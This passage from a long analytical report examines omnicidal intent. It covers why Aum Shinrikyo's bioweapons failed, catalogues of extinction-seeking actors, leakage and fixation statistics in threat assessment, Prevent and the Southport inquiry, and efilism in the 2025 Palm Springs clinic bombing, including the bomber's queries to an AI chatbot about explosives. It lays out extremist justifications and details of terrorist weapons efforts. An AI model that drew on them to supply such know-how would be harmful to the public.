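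Aum complicates Kallenborn and Ackerman's point that like-minded colleagues are hard to find. Its members joined for yoga and enlightenment, and Asahara and his disciples developed a motive for mass murder together over several years. Most never shared that motive, but ordinary members still worked in the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were helping to make. A dangerous group may therefore need only a dozen people who are willing to kill, if enough others trust them.

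### Why the biological programme failed

Much of what outsiders know about the failure comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011; second edition 2012), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the group, some of them in prison awaiting execution. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project. Bleek, who worked on its early stages, writes that apparently nobody had questioned the former leaders in detail about the biological programme before. Japanese investigators had been more interested in the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

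Danzig thought a mismatch of skills caused part of the biological programme's trouble, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the programme, had trained as a virologist, but its work depended on bacteria. Danzig said such work takes a "hands-on feel" that people get only from practice in a laboratory, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. This difference is a large part of his explanation for why the chemical programme did better.

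The way Aum organised the work added to its problems. Its top leaders ran the programmes themselves and did many of the menial jobs, which helped them keep the secret. But they also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and few people were in a position to contradict them. Aum avoided legitimate scientific suppliers because it feared its purchases might be traced, although buying from them would have made the work easier.

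Aum was also hasty and easily distracted. Its leaders took an interest in earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and Bleek describes their short attention spans and impatience with technical problems. They repeatedly moved on to the next stage without evidence that the last one had worked. In 1990 the group went ahead with the attacks even though its own tests had shown no effect.

Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and any of them might have been enough. If Aum had solved its first problem, it would probably have failed at the second or third. Asahara explained the failure differently, deciding that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

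The group kept trying despite all this. When police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in autumn 1990, Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. It began again in 1992, and when its biological weapons kept failing, it relied more on chemical ones. Danzig found it "striking that they kept coming back to this".

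Even the chemical programme succeeded only in part. Asahara ordered the subway attack about two days before it happened, and the group made mistakes in its hurry. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that without those mistakes, tens of thousands of people could have died. The staff did not name these experts, so the figure is hard to assess. Accounts of Aum's smaller attacks differ. Bleek reports that its attempts to assassinate individuals with chemicals other than sarin always failed, but the Senate staff report that members killed a man with another nerve agent in Osaka in December 1994.

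### What outsiders could have seen

Many warning signs were visible to outsiders before March 1995. Most events in this table come from a chronology by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The 1993 complaint figures come from *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*.

| Date | What outsiders could see | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1989 | Families told police that Aum was kidnapping and assaulting people | The abductions continued |
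| November 1989 | Sakamoto and his family vanished while he was working against Aum | Aum denied involvement, and members confessed only in 1995 |
| June and July 1993 | Neighbours of Aum's Tokyo headquarters made 41 complaints about foul smells on one day and 118 on the next | Members refused to let officials in, and checks outside found no obvious danger to health |
| September 1993 | Two members pleaded guilty in Australia to carrying dangerous chemicals on a plane | Aum went on with its chemical work |
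| June 1994 | Sarin killed people in Matsumoto, where Aum was fighting a court case | Suspicion fell on a local man |
| July 1994 | A strange smell spread from Aum's main commune, and plants nearby reportedly died | Members turned the police away, and the police did not pursue it |

The smells in 1993 came from one of the failed biological attacks. Bleek writes that police collected samples but that nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

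The law was one reason for this caution. In August 1989 Tokyo registered Aum as a religious corporation, which gave it large tax breaks and barred authorities from investigating its religious activities or doctrine. Officials took this protection to cover businesses too. They could still investigate crimes in theory, but Japanese experts told the Senate staff that this was close to impossible in practice. Japan had passed the law in 1947, with strong American influence, because the imperial government had persecuted religious groups. About 200,000 groups had registered under it, nearly all law-abiding. Aum's wealth grew from about $4.3 million to more than $1 billion in the six years after it registered.

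Aum recruited chemists, doctors and other graduates of elite universities, people with the kind of credentials that institutions trust. An outsider could have noticed this without finding it sinister. There is less evidence that Aum used front companies. The Senate staff's list of the group's members includes a man who ran companies affiliated with it. After the subway attack, Asahara claimed that the group's stocks of chemicals were for ordinary manufacturing, but experts who reviewed the claim for the staff did not believe it.

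Asahara himself also gave hints. He began to mention sarin in sermons in 1993, and members sang songs praising it. In April 1994, two months before the Matsumoto attack, he preached that aircraft were spraying his followers with poison gas. This was a kind of leakage, but he spoke as a victim and may well have believed the claim.

Police missed Aum in the Matsumoto investigation and suspected the wrong man because of a reasonable-looking clue. He was a former chemical salesman who kept chemicals at home, and they thought he had made the gas by accident while mixing weedkiller. It later turned out that nothing in his house could have produced it. In January 1995 Kyle Olson, an outside expert, concluded that Matsumoto had been a terrorist rehearsal and that the next attack would be in the Tokyo subway, though he did not name Aum. American agencies hadn't noticed the group at all. A senior US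 law enforcement official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, "They weren't on our radar screen."

The warning signs are clearer in hindsight, because anyone listing them already knows which group to look at. Several other religious leaders in 1980s Japan also preached a coming apocalypse but attacked nobody. After 1995 the Japanese media spent years looking for the "next Aum" and gave that label to numerous groups, none of which showed any violent tendencies, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project. The Chinese government cited Aum to justify its crackdown on the Falun Gong movement. The useful warnings were the missing people, the kidnapping complaints and the smells, and police could have investigated any of them without judging Aum's theology.

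### Two readings of one case

Some people find Aum's failure reassuring because the group had ample money, several years, its own buildings and some relevant training, and still could not make a working biological weapon. Most terrorist groups have much less. The opposite reading is that Aum kept trying after every failure, met little resistance from the police, and needed only better expertise. According to The Strategist, Aum could have killed tens of thousands with "perhaps only a little more time or luck". Danzig compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but one is loaded.

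Bleek finds grounds for both comfort and concern, and each fits a different part of Aum's record. The Strategist's claim is plausible for sarin, which Aum had already made and used, but much less plausible for biological weapons, where Aum still had several problems to solve. That difference matters a great deal for omnicidal intent, because a sarin attack that killed tens of thousands would not threaten humanity. To end the world, Aum would have needed governments to start a war over the attack.

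Better expertise might have solved several of the biological programme's problems together, since many of them came from the same lack of practical skill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) roughly assumes this when it argues that similar groups could do far more damage with AI assistance, though only controlled tests can show whether models supply the skill that Aum lacked. But Aum also ignored its own test results, and its leaders exaggerated their progress to a man they were afraid to disappoint. Good advice does not help much in an organisation like that. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) likewise counts organisation among the barriers that may remain.

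Aum shows that a private group can make a nerve agent and kill with it, and that educated people can persuade themselves that mass murder is an act of kindness. But one case can't show how often such groups arise or how the next one would fare, because Aum's failures might be typical or might have come from its own bad management. Much of the evidence also comes from accounts members gave many years later, some of them on death row. Some of these leaders had misled Asahara about their progress at the time.

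Aum still became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services, according to Ian Reader, a professor of Japanese studies. Specialists now debate whether the attention Aum received before September 2001 led the United States to underestimate the threat of more conventional attacks.

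## Other groups, lone attackers and the warnings they gave

Aum left court records, abandoned laboratories and former members willing to talk. Most other people who have wished for the end of humanity left much less, sometimes only a diary or a manifesto. *Who Would Destroy the World? Omnicidal Agents and Related Phenomena* (Torres, 2018) surveys real people who wanted humanity dead or civilisation destroyed.

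### Torres's catalogue

Torres drew the cases from history, and the test for including them is again whether the person would press a button that killed everyone. FJehn, who summarises the survey and a companion paper, lists six types. Apocalyptic terrorists expect the world to end and want to hasten it. "Misguided moral actors" conclude that humanity should go extinct, mostly because they believe that only suffering matters. Radical ecoterrorists want humans gone for the planet's sake, and idiosyncratic actors have a private grudge or a mixture of ideas that nobody else shares. The other two, a hostile superintelligence and belligerent extraterrestrials, are hypothetical.

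The meaning of "misguided" depends on Torres's own ethics at the time. According to FJehn, it refers to people who don't accept the transhumanist future that classical utilitarianism supposedly recommends. That definition would include many peaceful philosophers.

In *Agential Risks*, Torres suggests that the idiosyncratic type probably has the most potential members. That seems right, since people can hate humanity without following a doctrine or belonging to a group. They are also hard to search for because they share no vocabulary.

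The catalogue shows that such people have existed, but it is qualitative and does not measure how common they are. People generally enter a collection like this by publishing something or attacking somebody, so it would miss someone who wanted everyone dead but kept quiet, or who told a friend and later changed their mind. The people in the catalogue are therefore likely to be more violent, and more vocal, than others who have had the same wish. It also includes people who wanted to end civilisation but leave humans alive, so even a count of its entries would overstate the number of omnicidal people on record.

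The button test involves some guesswork. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, fell out with his town over zoning and in 2004 drove an armoured bulldozer through several buildings. He was the only person who died, and some sympathetic residents said he had tried not to hurt anyone. Torres uses him as a model for someone who might try to destroy civilisation, and asks what would happen if somebody like him bore a grudge against all of society. That is a fair question about the future, but it provides very little evidence about Heemeyer himself, because his quarrel was with one town.

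Even a well-documented case like Aum can be hard to classify. FJehn cites the scholar Mark Juergensmeyer, who concluded from interviews with members that they expected outside forces to start the apocalypse. Their leaders' plans for Tokyo suggest a more active role, but the leaders may well have told ordinary members a gentler story.

Meggitt goes further in *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, arguing that there are good grounds for abandoning one of the types, apocalyptic terrorism, entirely, because researchers use "apocalyptic" as another word for "religious" and assume that a believer's ideas about the end of the world always override all their other beliefs. Few specialists in religion have contributed to the research. Meggitt expects the term to survive anyway and asks terrorism researchers to define it more narrowly.

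Another criticism is that the catalogue looks at the wrong people. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, argues that large institutions such as armed forces, fossil fuel companies and big technology firms create most of the danger, because individuals lack the resources. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres accepts that these institutions, which Kemp calls "Agents of Doom", matter too and proposes combining the two approaches. Kemp may be right about where most of the risk comes from, but these institutions do not want everyone dead, so his argument is more about how much attention omnicidal people deserve than how to recognise them.

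### What they wanted and what they did

The gap between the wish and the deed is large in nearly every case, and it takes different forms.

| Case | Wish or belief | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heaven's Gate, United States, 1997 | The Earth was about to be "recycled", and a chosen few could escape by leaving their bodies | 39 members killed themselves |
| Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, Uganda, 2000 | An apocalypse that its leaders had prophesied | The sect killed 778 people after the prophecy failed and members became restless |
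| Gaia Liberation Front | Human extinction, to save the planet | It published a manifesto and has no known attacks |
| James Lee, United States, 2010 | An end to human births and to civilisation | He took hostages at a Discovery Channel building, and police shot him dead |
| Eric Harris, United States, 1999 | To kill mankind, according to his diaries | He and an accomplice killed 13 people at their school and injured 21 |

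Both sects expected the world to end, and the people who died were overwhelmingly their own followers. Members of Heaven's Gate had no reason to kill outsiders, since they thought the planet's fate was already settled and only wanted to leave. The Ugandan sect killed more people than most terrorist attacks do, but it did so during an internal crisis. Aum's first victims were also members. Doomsday sects seem to be most dangerous to their own members, which is one reason to take relatives' complaints seriously.

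Torres finds it intriguing that no notable group has combined suicide with omnicide. The sects that accepted their own deaths did not try to kill everyone else. This is mildly reassuring, but Torres warns that it may not last, because the ingredients of such an ideology are already in the culture.

The Gaia Liberation Front's writings come closest to expressing omnicidal intent, but the group took no action. It is hard to know how seriously to take such writing. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a 1989 article in *Earth First! Journal*, a radical environmentalist magazine, that called for research into how to eliminate humans and no other species. The article gave humanity a crude joke name in mock Latin and ended with a slogan about equal rights. A reader today cannot tell from the words alone whether it was a sincere appeal, a provocation or a bad joke. Someone reviewing a chatbot conversation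 would have the same difficulty, but could at least look at what else the user had written.

Lee did act, taking hostages and demanding that the Discovery Channel broadcast programmes on how to improve nature and reverse civilisation. He also wanted people to stop having children. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. Torres may be right, but pressing that button would cause extinction without killing anybody, so it would fall outside a strict definition of omnicidal intent. Lee's demand for programmes also suggests that he believed the public could still be persuaded.

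The Columbine attackers planted bombs that failed to explode, and Torres notes that all 488 students in the cafeteria might have died if the bombs had worked. Even so, the two boys planned to attack only one school. They wanted the attack to be as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing four years earlier, which suggests they were thinking about an audience. A killer who hopes for fame needs people to survive and remember him. Kallenborn and Ackerman ask who would hear a terrorist's message if every human were dead, and they can only suggest God, nature, aliens or some future species. Harris was a teenager writing in a diary, so his entries don't have to be consistent, and he may have wanted fame at some moments and everyone dead at others.

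### Nihilistic violent extremism

An American investigator who read those diaries today might well classify the case as nihilistic violent extremism. The US Justice Department was using the term by April 2025, when it announced charges against two men it accused of leading a network called 764.

Groups such as 764 extort people with sexual images. In *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, Neves (2026) places them within the Com, a larger online network that also includes cybercriminals. Some members of Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$, two prolific hacking groups, also belong to nihilistic groups. The recorded harms include child sexual exploitation, coerced suicide, animal torture, and incitement to arson and murder. Cases linked to the Com have harmed at least 5,040 people or organisations in the past five years, and Neves thinks this is probably a large undercount.

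The number is alarming, but very little of this looks like a wish to end humanity. Extortionists need living victims who are frightened enough to obey, hackers generally want money, and people who commit cruelties to impress an online group need that group to survive. No one seems to have published a count of the cases in this category that involve omnicidal intent. Given what the networks do, the share is probably very small, and the figure of 5,040 victims cannot be used to estimate how many people want everyone dead.

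School attackers are more likely examples, though they don't fit the category neatly either. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, groups the shootings at Abundant Life Christian School and Antioch High School with the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, and argues that all three attacks "defied straightforward ideological classification". The two school attackers left online traces that mixed racial hatred with despair and admiration for earlier mass killers, whose ranks they hoped to join. Their hope for recognition is a reason to doubt that they wanted everyone dead.

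"Nihilistic" may not describe such people well. Racial hatred has definite targets, and a label that stresses hatred of society in general can hide whom an attacker hated most. The category also includes both sextortion rings and solitary school shooters. Police can trace a ring through its victims and payments, but a solitary attacker may have neither. A teenager who talks about self-harm in a ring's chats may be someone the ring is coercing, and treating a coerced teenager as an extremist would add to the damage.

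The overlap with cybercrime creates a practical problem for AI companies, which tend to hire separately for extremism and cybercrime. One team could know a user as a fraudster while another receives his threats. Companies' public reports on misuse also mostly concern cybercriminals. Neves reports that extremists have used AI mainly for translation and propaganda, and more recently for planning attacks, but that they remain well behind cybercriminals. Neves recommends that companies report on both kinds of misuse together and have specialists in both assess difficult cases.

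### What attackers reveal beforehand

People who carry out attacks have often told someone beforehand. A 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters found that 56 per cent had revealed their intent to another person. In 2014, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert published a study of 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorism alone or nearly alone. They found that 64 per cent had told family or friends that they wanted to take part in terrorist activity. Both studies predate the wide use of chatbots, so they cannot show how many attackers would confide in one.

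These percentages give the share of attackers who said alarming things. They are useful to a worried parent or teacher, because they mean that a warning might well come, but much less useful to a reviewer judging a stranger. The reviewer needs to know what share of the people who say such things will attack. That depends mostly on how many harmless people talk the same way, and a study of attackers includes none of them.

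An invented example shows how little the leakage rate matters here. Suppose a country has 100 future attackers, 60 of whom say something alarming beforehand, and 60,000 other people who make similar remarks but never hurt anyone. About 1 in 1,000 of the people who make such remarks will attack. If all 100 attackers made them, the figure would rise only to about 1 in 600. But if reviewers could find a kind of remark made by the same 60 attackers and only 6,000 harmless people, the figure would be about 1 in 100. The problem is again low precision, and the way to raise precision is to find signs that are rare among harmless people.

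A named place and a date are probably signs of that kind, but "everyone should die" is not, because people say it when they are angry, drunk, heartbroken or quoting a song. Talk of killing everyone has no particular target, so it tends to lack the details that make other threats easier to assess, and someone who means it can sound much vaguer than someone who wants to kill a former boss.

The revenge people imagine is also often "wildly disproportionate" to the event that prompted it, according to Manuel Eisner, one of the researchers on a study of violent fantasies in young people. A bullied pupil may imagine the whole world burning. The University of Cambridge reports that the study found the effect of being victimised on such fantasies did not fade as the young people grew up. The study did not test whether the fantasies lead to violence, but Eisner would not treat them as harmless, because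 criminologists consistently find that victims often become offenders.

Besides leakage, threat assessors look for signs such as fixation, an intense preoccupation with a person or a cause, accompanied by a decline in the person's social life or work. Meloy and Rahman (2025), in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs and Targeted Violence*, report that fixation came before 80 per cent of acts of targeted violence. They think fixation is usually driven by an extreme overvalued belief, which, unlike a delusion, other people share. Their cases include mass attackers, assassins of public figures and lone terrorists.

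The 80 per cent has the same limitation as the leakage figures, since it describes people who went on to attack. Plenty of people are intensely preoccupied with a cause and never attack anyone. The second half of the definition narrows the group, but a chatbot company would struggle to tell who meets it. The company can read hundreds of a user's messages about human extinction, but it won't know that the user has stopped going to work unless the user mentions it, whereas a colleague would notice within days.

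Lankford (2018) is more hopeful about prevention. He points out that long planning can make an attack deadlier but also gives other people far more chances to intervene. He wants the public and mental health professionals to know the main warning signs so that they can step in or ask for help, and he thinks the same knowledge could help police decide which suspects are most likely to attack. He accepts that it is often impossible to know for certain what somebody will do, but most of the responses he has in mind don't require certainty. A teacher can ask a pupil what is wrong on fairly weak evidence, and little is lost if the pupil is fine.

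### Prevent and the Southport attacker

Britain collects warnings of this kind on a national scale. Its Prevent programme tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism, and since 2015 the law has required certain public bodies to refer anyone they believe is susceptible to radicalisation. According to the National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), counter-terrorism police assess the referrals, and cases that go further reach a Channel panel, where police, council, social care and health staff decide together whether to arrange support. England and Wales have 159 of these panels.

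Referrals to the UK's anti-radicalisation scheme rose 37 per cent in a year, to just under 10,000 between October 2024 and October 2025, according to Reuters figures in B.T.'s *Storbritannien henviser flere til antiradikaliseringsprogram* (2026). The French news agency AFP puts the total slightly above 10,000, as reported in Europe 1's *Radicalisation : une hausse record des signalements au Royaume-Uni* (2026). Children aged 11 to 15 made up 36 per cent of referrals. Extreme right-wing concerns were the most common among referrals that involved an ideology, according to CNA's *UK reports record numbers referred to anti-radicalisation scheme* (2026).

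Many of these referrals involve no clear ideology, and the National Audit Office finds that their share is growing. Panels are discussing more borderline cases, so councils are more likely to treat similar people differently. The auditors found evidence that Prevent helps those who receive support. They could not reach their usual verdict on value for money, because it is inherently difficult to prove that the programme reduces terrorism. When no attack happens, it is hard to know whether Prevent stopped one or none would have happened anyway.

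At least 65 per cent of referrals of children to Prevent from schools and colleges ended with the case returning to an education setting, according to the Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026). A child may be fixated on violence without being at any risk of becoming a terrorist, so this figure is not a false positive rate. Prevent may be right to decline the referral of such a child, but the school is still left with the problem it asked for help with.

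That gap had deadly consequences in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class with a knife, killing three girls aged six, seven and nine and injuring ten other people. He is serving a life sentence with a minimum of 52 years. People worried about him had referred him to Prevent three times before the attack, and officials had closed all three referrals, V2 Radio reported in *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*.

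The government set up a public inquiry led by Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge. It held its first hearings between July and November 2025 and published its first report on 13 April 2026, according to 5 Essex's *Southport Inquiry’s first Report published* (2026). Fulford concluded that the attack "could and should have been prevented" if the attacker's parents and state agencies had acted as his well-known fixation on violence grew, Michigan Public (2026) reports. He was struck by the "sheer number of missed opportunities" over many years.

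One of these came in 2022, when the boy was caught on a bus with a knife. Fulford found that if officers had judged the incident in the light of his history, they would have arrested him and then found out about the terrorist manual and poison ingredients he had. On its own, carrying a knife could have been the act of a frightened or reckless teenager. His earlier referrals made it much more worrying, but the agencies recorded and shared information poorly, and none of them understood the full risk.

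Jacques (2026), in *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*, reports that Fulford also described "a fundamental failure" by every organisation involved to take ownership of that risk. So many bodies knew something about the boy that each could assume another was dealing with him. He was a false negative in screening terms, even though screening had picked him out three times. A more sensitive filter would only have produced a fourth referral, because nobody had the job of following him up.

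Fulford's findings are persuasive about this one boy, but they don't show that three referrals make a person likely to kill. That would depend on how many other people have had three referrals and hurt nobody. The published findings describe a boy fixated on violence, not one who wanted humanity to end. If, for illustration, 10 of the 10,000 people referred in a year would otherwise go on to kill, the panels would be looking for one person in a thousand. Those thousand have usually been met and found worrying by a teacher, doctor or police officer, whereas an AI company starts with everyone who has an account.

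A case like Southport naturally leads people to refer more cases and close fewer. Referrals rose sharply after the attack, though the published totals don't show how much of the rise it caused. Each extra referral takes time away from the others, and the National Audit Office thinks the Home Office, the interior ministry that runs Prevent, has not done enough to understand or respond to this pressure. It wants the ministry to agree a single view of how serious a case must be before a panel takes it. It also sees little justification for Prevent's underspending in recent years, when local staff already had too much work.

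The government is still deciding who should handle people who are fixated on violence but have no cause. In July 2026 the Home Office created a cross-government taskforce to strengthen Prevent, after a report on the lessons of Southport and the murder of the MP David Amess (Civil Service World, *Home Office creates cross-government taskforce to bolster Prevent programme*, 2026). The Southport inquiry opened its second phase on 8 September with two weeks of seminar-style hearings on violence-fixated individuals (Barlow, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*, 2026).

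Merrick (2026) reports in *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* that the inquiry also heard councils need guidance on people who are prone to violence, so that staff don't have to decide whether somebody is a potential terrorist. That seems sensible, because a boy who keeps carrying knives needs attention whatever he believes, and a council can give it without first working out his ideology.

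## Efilism, promortalism and the Palm Springs bombing

Guy Edward Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, described his ideology in writing. He called himself a promortalist, wanted efilism to win and also cited antinatalism. Most people who discuss these views, some of them professors, have never hurt anyone. The views differ a good deal in whether they could justify an attack.

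### Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar made the best-known case for antinatalism in his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*. He compares a situation in which a person exists with one in which that person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

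The asymmetry is in the right-hand column. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody, and a person who never exists can't be deprived of anything. He appeals to the ordinary reaction that people feel sad about suffering in a distant country but don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an empty island. On his view, never existing has no drawback for the person who would have existed, while existing always has one because every life contains some pain. He concludes that coming into existence is a harm even to someone whose life is mostly happy.

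Most critics deny that this asymmetry exists. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts it but argues that it doesn't show that never existing is better. Even the antinatalists Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, call the asymmetry "incomprehensible". They argue instead that parents can give their children's lives a purpose only by steering the children towards parenthood before they can think for themselves.

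The table compares existing with never existing, so it does not cover people who are already alive and could lose something by dying. Benatar made this point in an essay after the bombing. He regards death as a very serious harm, so in his view no one who has been born can stop existing without being harmed. Killing others also violates their right to decide whether death would be the lesser harm. He thinks having children is wrong but should stay legal, and he has repeatedly opposed violence in pursuit of antinatalism.

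Some philosophers doubt that Benatar can stop at antinatalism. Sullivan-Bissett, in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, argues that the asymmetry leads to promortalism. One argument for this draws on the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who held that death cannot harm the dead because they no longer exist. If people who never exist can't be deprived, it is not obvious why people who have stopped existing can be. Benatar answers that death deprives a person of the good things in life and that it also annihilates the person. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, examines both answers and describes the question as unresolved.

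Much of this debate is an attack on antinatalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists promortalism among the objections to it, on the grounds that any argument that leads to promortalism must contain a mistake. Even if Benatar's critics are right, their argument shows only what would be better for the person who dies. Justifying the killing of a person who would rather live would require another premise, and Benatar's appeal to rights is a reason to reject that premise.

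### The world-exploder and one reply

Negative utilitarians have more trouble rejecting that step, because their theory in its simplest form counts only suffering and leaves out rights. In 1958, R. N. Smart objected to the theory by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian would have to say that the ruler has a duty to use it.

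One reply changes the theory to count people's need not to have others override their autonomy, as well as their need not to suffer. When meeting some people's needs would frustrate other people's, the theory calls for a fuller ethical analysis instead of adding up the totals. Destroying everybody would be such a case, since most people want to go on living. Not adding up the totals is essential, because the suffering of all future generations might otherwise outweigh the autonomy of the people alive today. But it also makes the theory less definite, and a critic could say that the fuller analysis, rather than the theory, decides whether destroying everybody is wrong.

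Matti Häyry, the Finnish co-author of the book on procreative self-corruption, rejects the exploder's conclusion because he is unwilling to impose his will on "a self-conscious collective that wants to live", as quoted in Humanize (2024), a hostile commentary. The commentary then asks, as a reproach, why someone so opposed to suffering would spare wild animals, which suffer far more than most people do. Efilists ask the same question in earnest.

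### Efilism and the red button

Efilism grew out of videos by an American YouTuber, Gary Mosher, who calls himself Inmendham. He describes life as four linked forces: consumption, reproduction, cannibalism and addiction. In his view, addiction drives the rest, because creatures crave things, suffer when they go without and harm others to get them. The main efilist forum on Reddit, r/Efilism, described DNA and the suffering of conscious beings as "the greatest problem in the universe", according to The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025). Mosher seems to care more about whether people agree with him than about how they act. He has said he wouldn't mind if an antinatalist had a child, as long as they understood the principle.

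If everyone stopped having children, humans would die out and wild animals would go on suffering. Efilists therefore ask whether humans, as the only beings able to intervene, should end other sentient life before dying out themselves. Benatar thinks it might be better if wild animals did not breed, but he calls such plans hubris because humans have a poor record of reducing suffering. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, also calls efilism hubris, but he objects because he wants the rest of nature to thrive.

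Efilists often discuss their view through a thought experiment about a red button that would end all sentient life at once and without pain. Because the button would cause no fear or grief and could not fail, the main remaining objection is that nobody has agreed to it. An efilist can answer that nobody agreed to be born either, and that leaving the button alone condemns future creatures to lives they never agreed to. A defender of consent can reply that the living can be asked, and that most would refuse.

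Saying you would press the button is a fairly weak sign of omnicidal intent. The answer has no consequences because the button is hypothetical, and a student might say yes in a seminar to see where the argument goes. The example also leaves out everything a real attack involves. A negative utilitarian might press the button and still condemn every bombing in history, because bombs cause pain and have never come close to ending all pain.

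Writers disagree about what promortalists believe. In *Murder of the Universe?*, an analysis for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), Pozzoli (2025) says they accept or even promote suicide but oppose harming others. In *Killing for Nothing*, an analysis for Lawfare, Baumgartner (2025) treats promortalism as a step beyond efilism because it holds that sentient beings should die sooner rather than later, "whether voluntarily or involuntarily". Promortalism as philosophers define it is narrower than either description, since it only compares dying with living on.

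| View | What its holders want | Consent | Violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benatar's antinatalism | No new sentient beings | The living decide about their own deaths, and reproduction stays legal | Opposed |
| Promortalism | Death sooner rather than later | Required according to Pozzoli, but not according to Baumgartner | Disputed in the same way |
| Efilism | The end of all sentient life | The red button overrides it | Holders disagree |

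### The bombing

Much of the public evidence comes from a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, which prosecutors summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Bartkus, who was 25 and lived in Twentynine Palms, California, drove a car bomb to American Reproductive Centers, a clinic that offers in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and set it off. The explosion killed him and injured four other people, all of whom went home after treatment, according to LAist. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that it wrecked the building and scattered debris across 250 yards. It was a Saturday and the clinic had no patients. *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life'* (Raza and Tucker, 2025) reports that all the embryos survived.

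The affidavit gives Bartkus's motive as "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology". Abortion seems to have had little to do with it. Bartkus apparently used "pro-lifers" to mean anyone in favour of creating life, according to The Washington Times (2025), and he called IVF the epitome of their ideology. He said in a recording that he was angry that he existed and that nobody had obtained his consent. An FBI spokesperson named antinatalism as the believed motive. Benatar objects to press coverage that emphasises antinatalism, because promortalism is much more clearly connected with a supposed justification for killing.

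Bartkus also had personal reasons. His website offered a recording of his "suicide & bombing", and he wrote there that he had borderline personality disorder. He had recently lost his best friend, according to Gizmodo's *Reddit Bans Fringe Anti-Humanity Group After Attack on Palm Springs IVF Clinic*. ASIS International reports that Brian Levin, founder of the Center for the Study of Hate and Extremism, thinks suicidal despair drove the attack and an obscure ideology then served to justify it. That is a plausible explanation of the final decision, but the loss of his friend can't have started the preparations, which were already months old when the friend died about a month before the bombing.

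By his own account, Bartkus wanted everyone dead, and he hoped for the "sterilizing" of the planet, animals included. Yet he attacked one clinic on a day when it was closed, and said the bomb would cause destruction and "possibly death". His stated aim was to get people's attention. If the affidavit and his recordings are accurate, he is one of the clearest cases of someone with an omnicidal wish using a weapon, though he wasn't trying to kill everyone with it.

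Daniel Park, 32, of Kent, Washington, was accused of helping Bartkus. The two men had met in antinatalist forums, according to *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025). Prosecutors said that Park sent Bartkus about 180 pounds of a chemical used to make explosives and paid for another 90 pounds days before the attack. Park had bought the chemical in several online orders since October 2022. He stayed with Bartkus from 25 January to 8 February 2025, and relatives said that the two ran "experiments" in a detached garage.

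A month before the bombing, someone on social media asked Park whether he would press a button that would wipe out a tribe and speed up the extinction of life on Earth. He wrote "Yes", according to The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025). The efilists' red button kills everyone at once and painlessly. Park's answer is more worrying because he accepted the killing of some people as a step towards the end of the rest. Even so, someone who read that reply in April 2025 would have had little reason to think he was shipping chemicals.

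Park flew to Europe four days after the attack. Polish authorities detained him on 30 May, and FBI agents arrested him in New York on 3 June. Prosecutors charged him with providing and attempting to provide material support to terrorists, which carries up to 15 years in prison. He died in federal custody in Los Angeles on 24 June, before the allegations against him went to trial. Newsday (2025) reported that prison officials gave no cause of death at the time, but The Korea Daily relayed a Los Angeles Times report that it was suicide.

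### The AI chat application

According to the complaint, Bartkus asked an AI chat application about explosives three days before Park arrived, almost four months before the bombing. The New York Times reports that investigators believed both men had used the chatbot, but the Justice Department's summary mentions only Bartkus using it.

How much the chatbot helped is unclear. Investigators found several written recipes for explosives at Bartkus's home, and Park had handwritten notes of his own, so the men had other sources. Laboratory analysis could not conclusively establish that the chemical Park sent was in the bomb. The case shows that a man who wanted everyone dead asked an AI system about explosives, but not that it helped him.

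### How antinatalists and efilists responded

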